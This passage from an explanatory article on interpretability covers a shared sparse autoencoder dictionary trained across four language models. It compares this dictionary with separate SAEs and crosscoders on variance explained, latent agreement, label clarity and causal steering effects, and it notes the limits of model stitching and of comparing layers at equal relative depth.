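2. Encode the activations, rescale the codes so that no model dominates, and add them up. The 128 latents with the largest totals become active in all the models.
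3. Rebuild each model's activation from its own code and also from the codes of the other three.
4. In half of the training steps, let one randomly chosen model select the latents alone, so that the dictionary later works without the others.

The last step fixes a weakness of crosscoders, which are designed to take every model's activations as input. When SharedSAE selected latents from one model's activations alone, it explained 80.3% of the variance on average, against 83.1% for separate SAEs and 57.4% for a crosscoder. When it selected latents independently for each of the four models, the selections shared about 59 of 128 latents per token. The strengths of the same latent in different models had a median correlation of 0.785, 1.8 times the figure for separately trained SAEs matched afterwards.

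The training encourages the models to choose the same latents, so this agreement is partly built in. The labels are a more independent test. A language model wrote labels for the latents, and Ognev and colleagues kept those that were very clear in at least one model. Across all four models, these labels had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1. But only about 17% of the latents had a shared label that met the threshold, so most of the dictionary lacks a reliable label. The dictionary also has familiar SAE problems, such as two separate latents for "United".

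### Similar features with different effects

Testing whether two representations play the same causal role requires an intervention. One option is model stitching, which connects the first part of one model to the last part of another through a learned map. Huh and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for good image captioning. Good performance shows that the second model can use information from the first, but not that the two models computed the same features, and the learned map may account for some of the performance.

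One can change the same single latent in each model and compare the effects. Ognev and colleagues scored how well labels described when latents activate, and these scores had a correlation of 0.93 across models. Scores for how well the labels predicted the effect of changing the latents had a correlation of only 0.37. Those scores were low in every model, and noise in them would also lower the correlation. A separate score for the latents' influence on the output had a correlation of 0.48.

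Amplifying some shared latents moved all four models towards the same concept, but latents that detected particular tokens never steered any of the models. Ognev and colleagues therefore describe the functional agreement as partial. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward latents for having the same effects across models.

Models can also perform the same function at different relative depths. Ahmad and colleagues found the main true-or-false neurons at depths from 56% to 86% across four models, so a comparison at equal relative depth could have missed the similarity. A researcher can use a latent's label from one model to find candidates in another, but has to repeat the ablation and patching there before claiming that the second model uses them in the same way.
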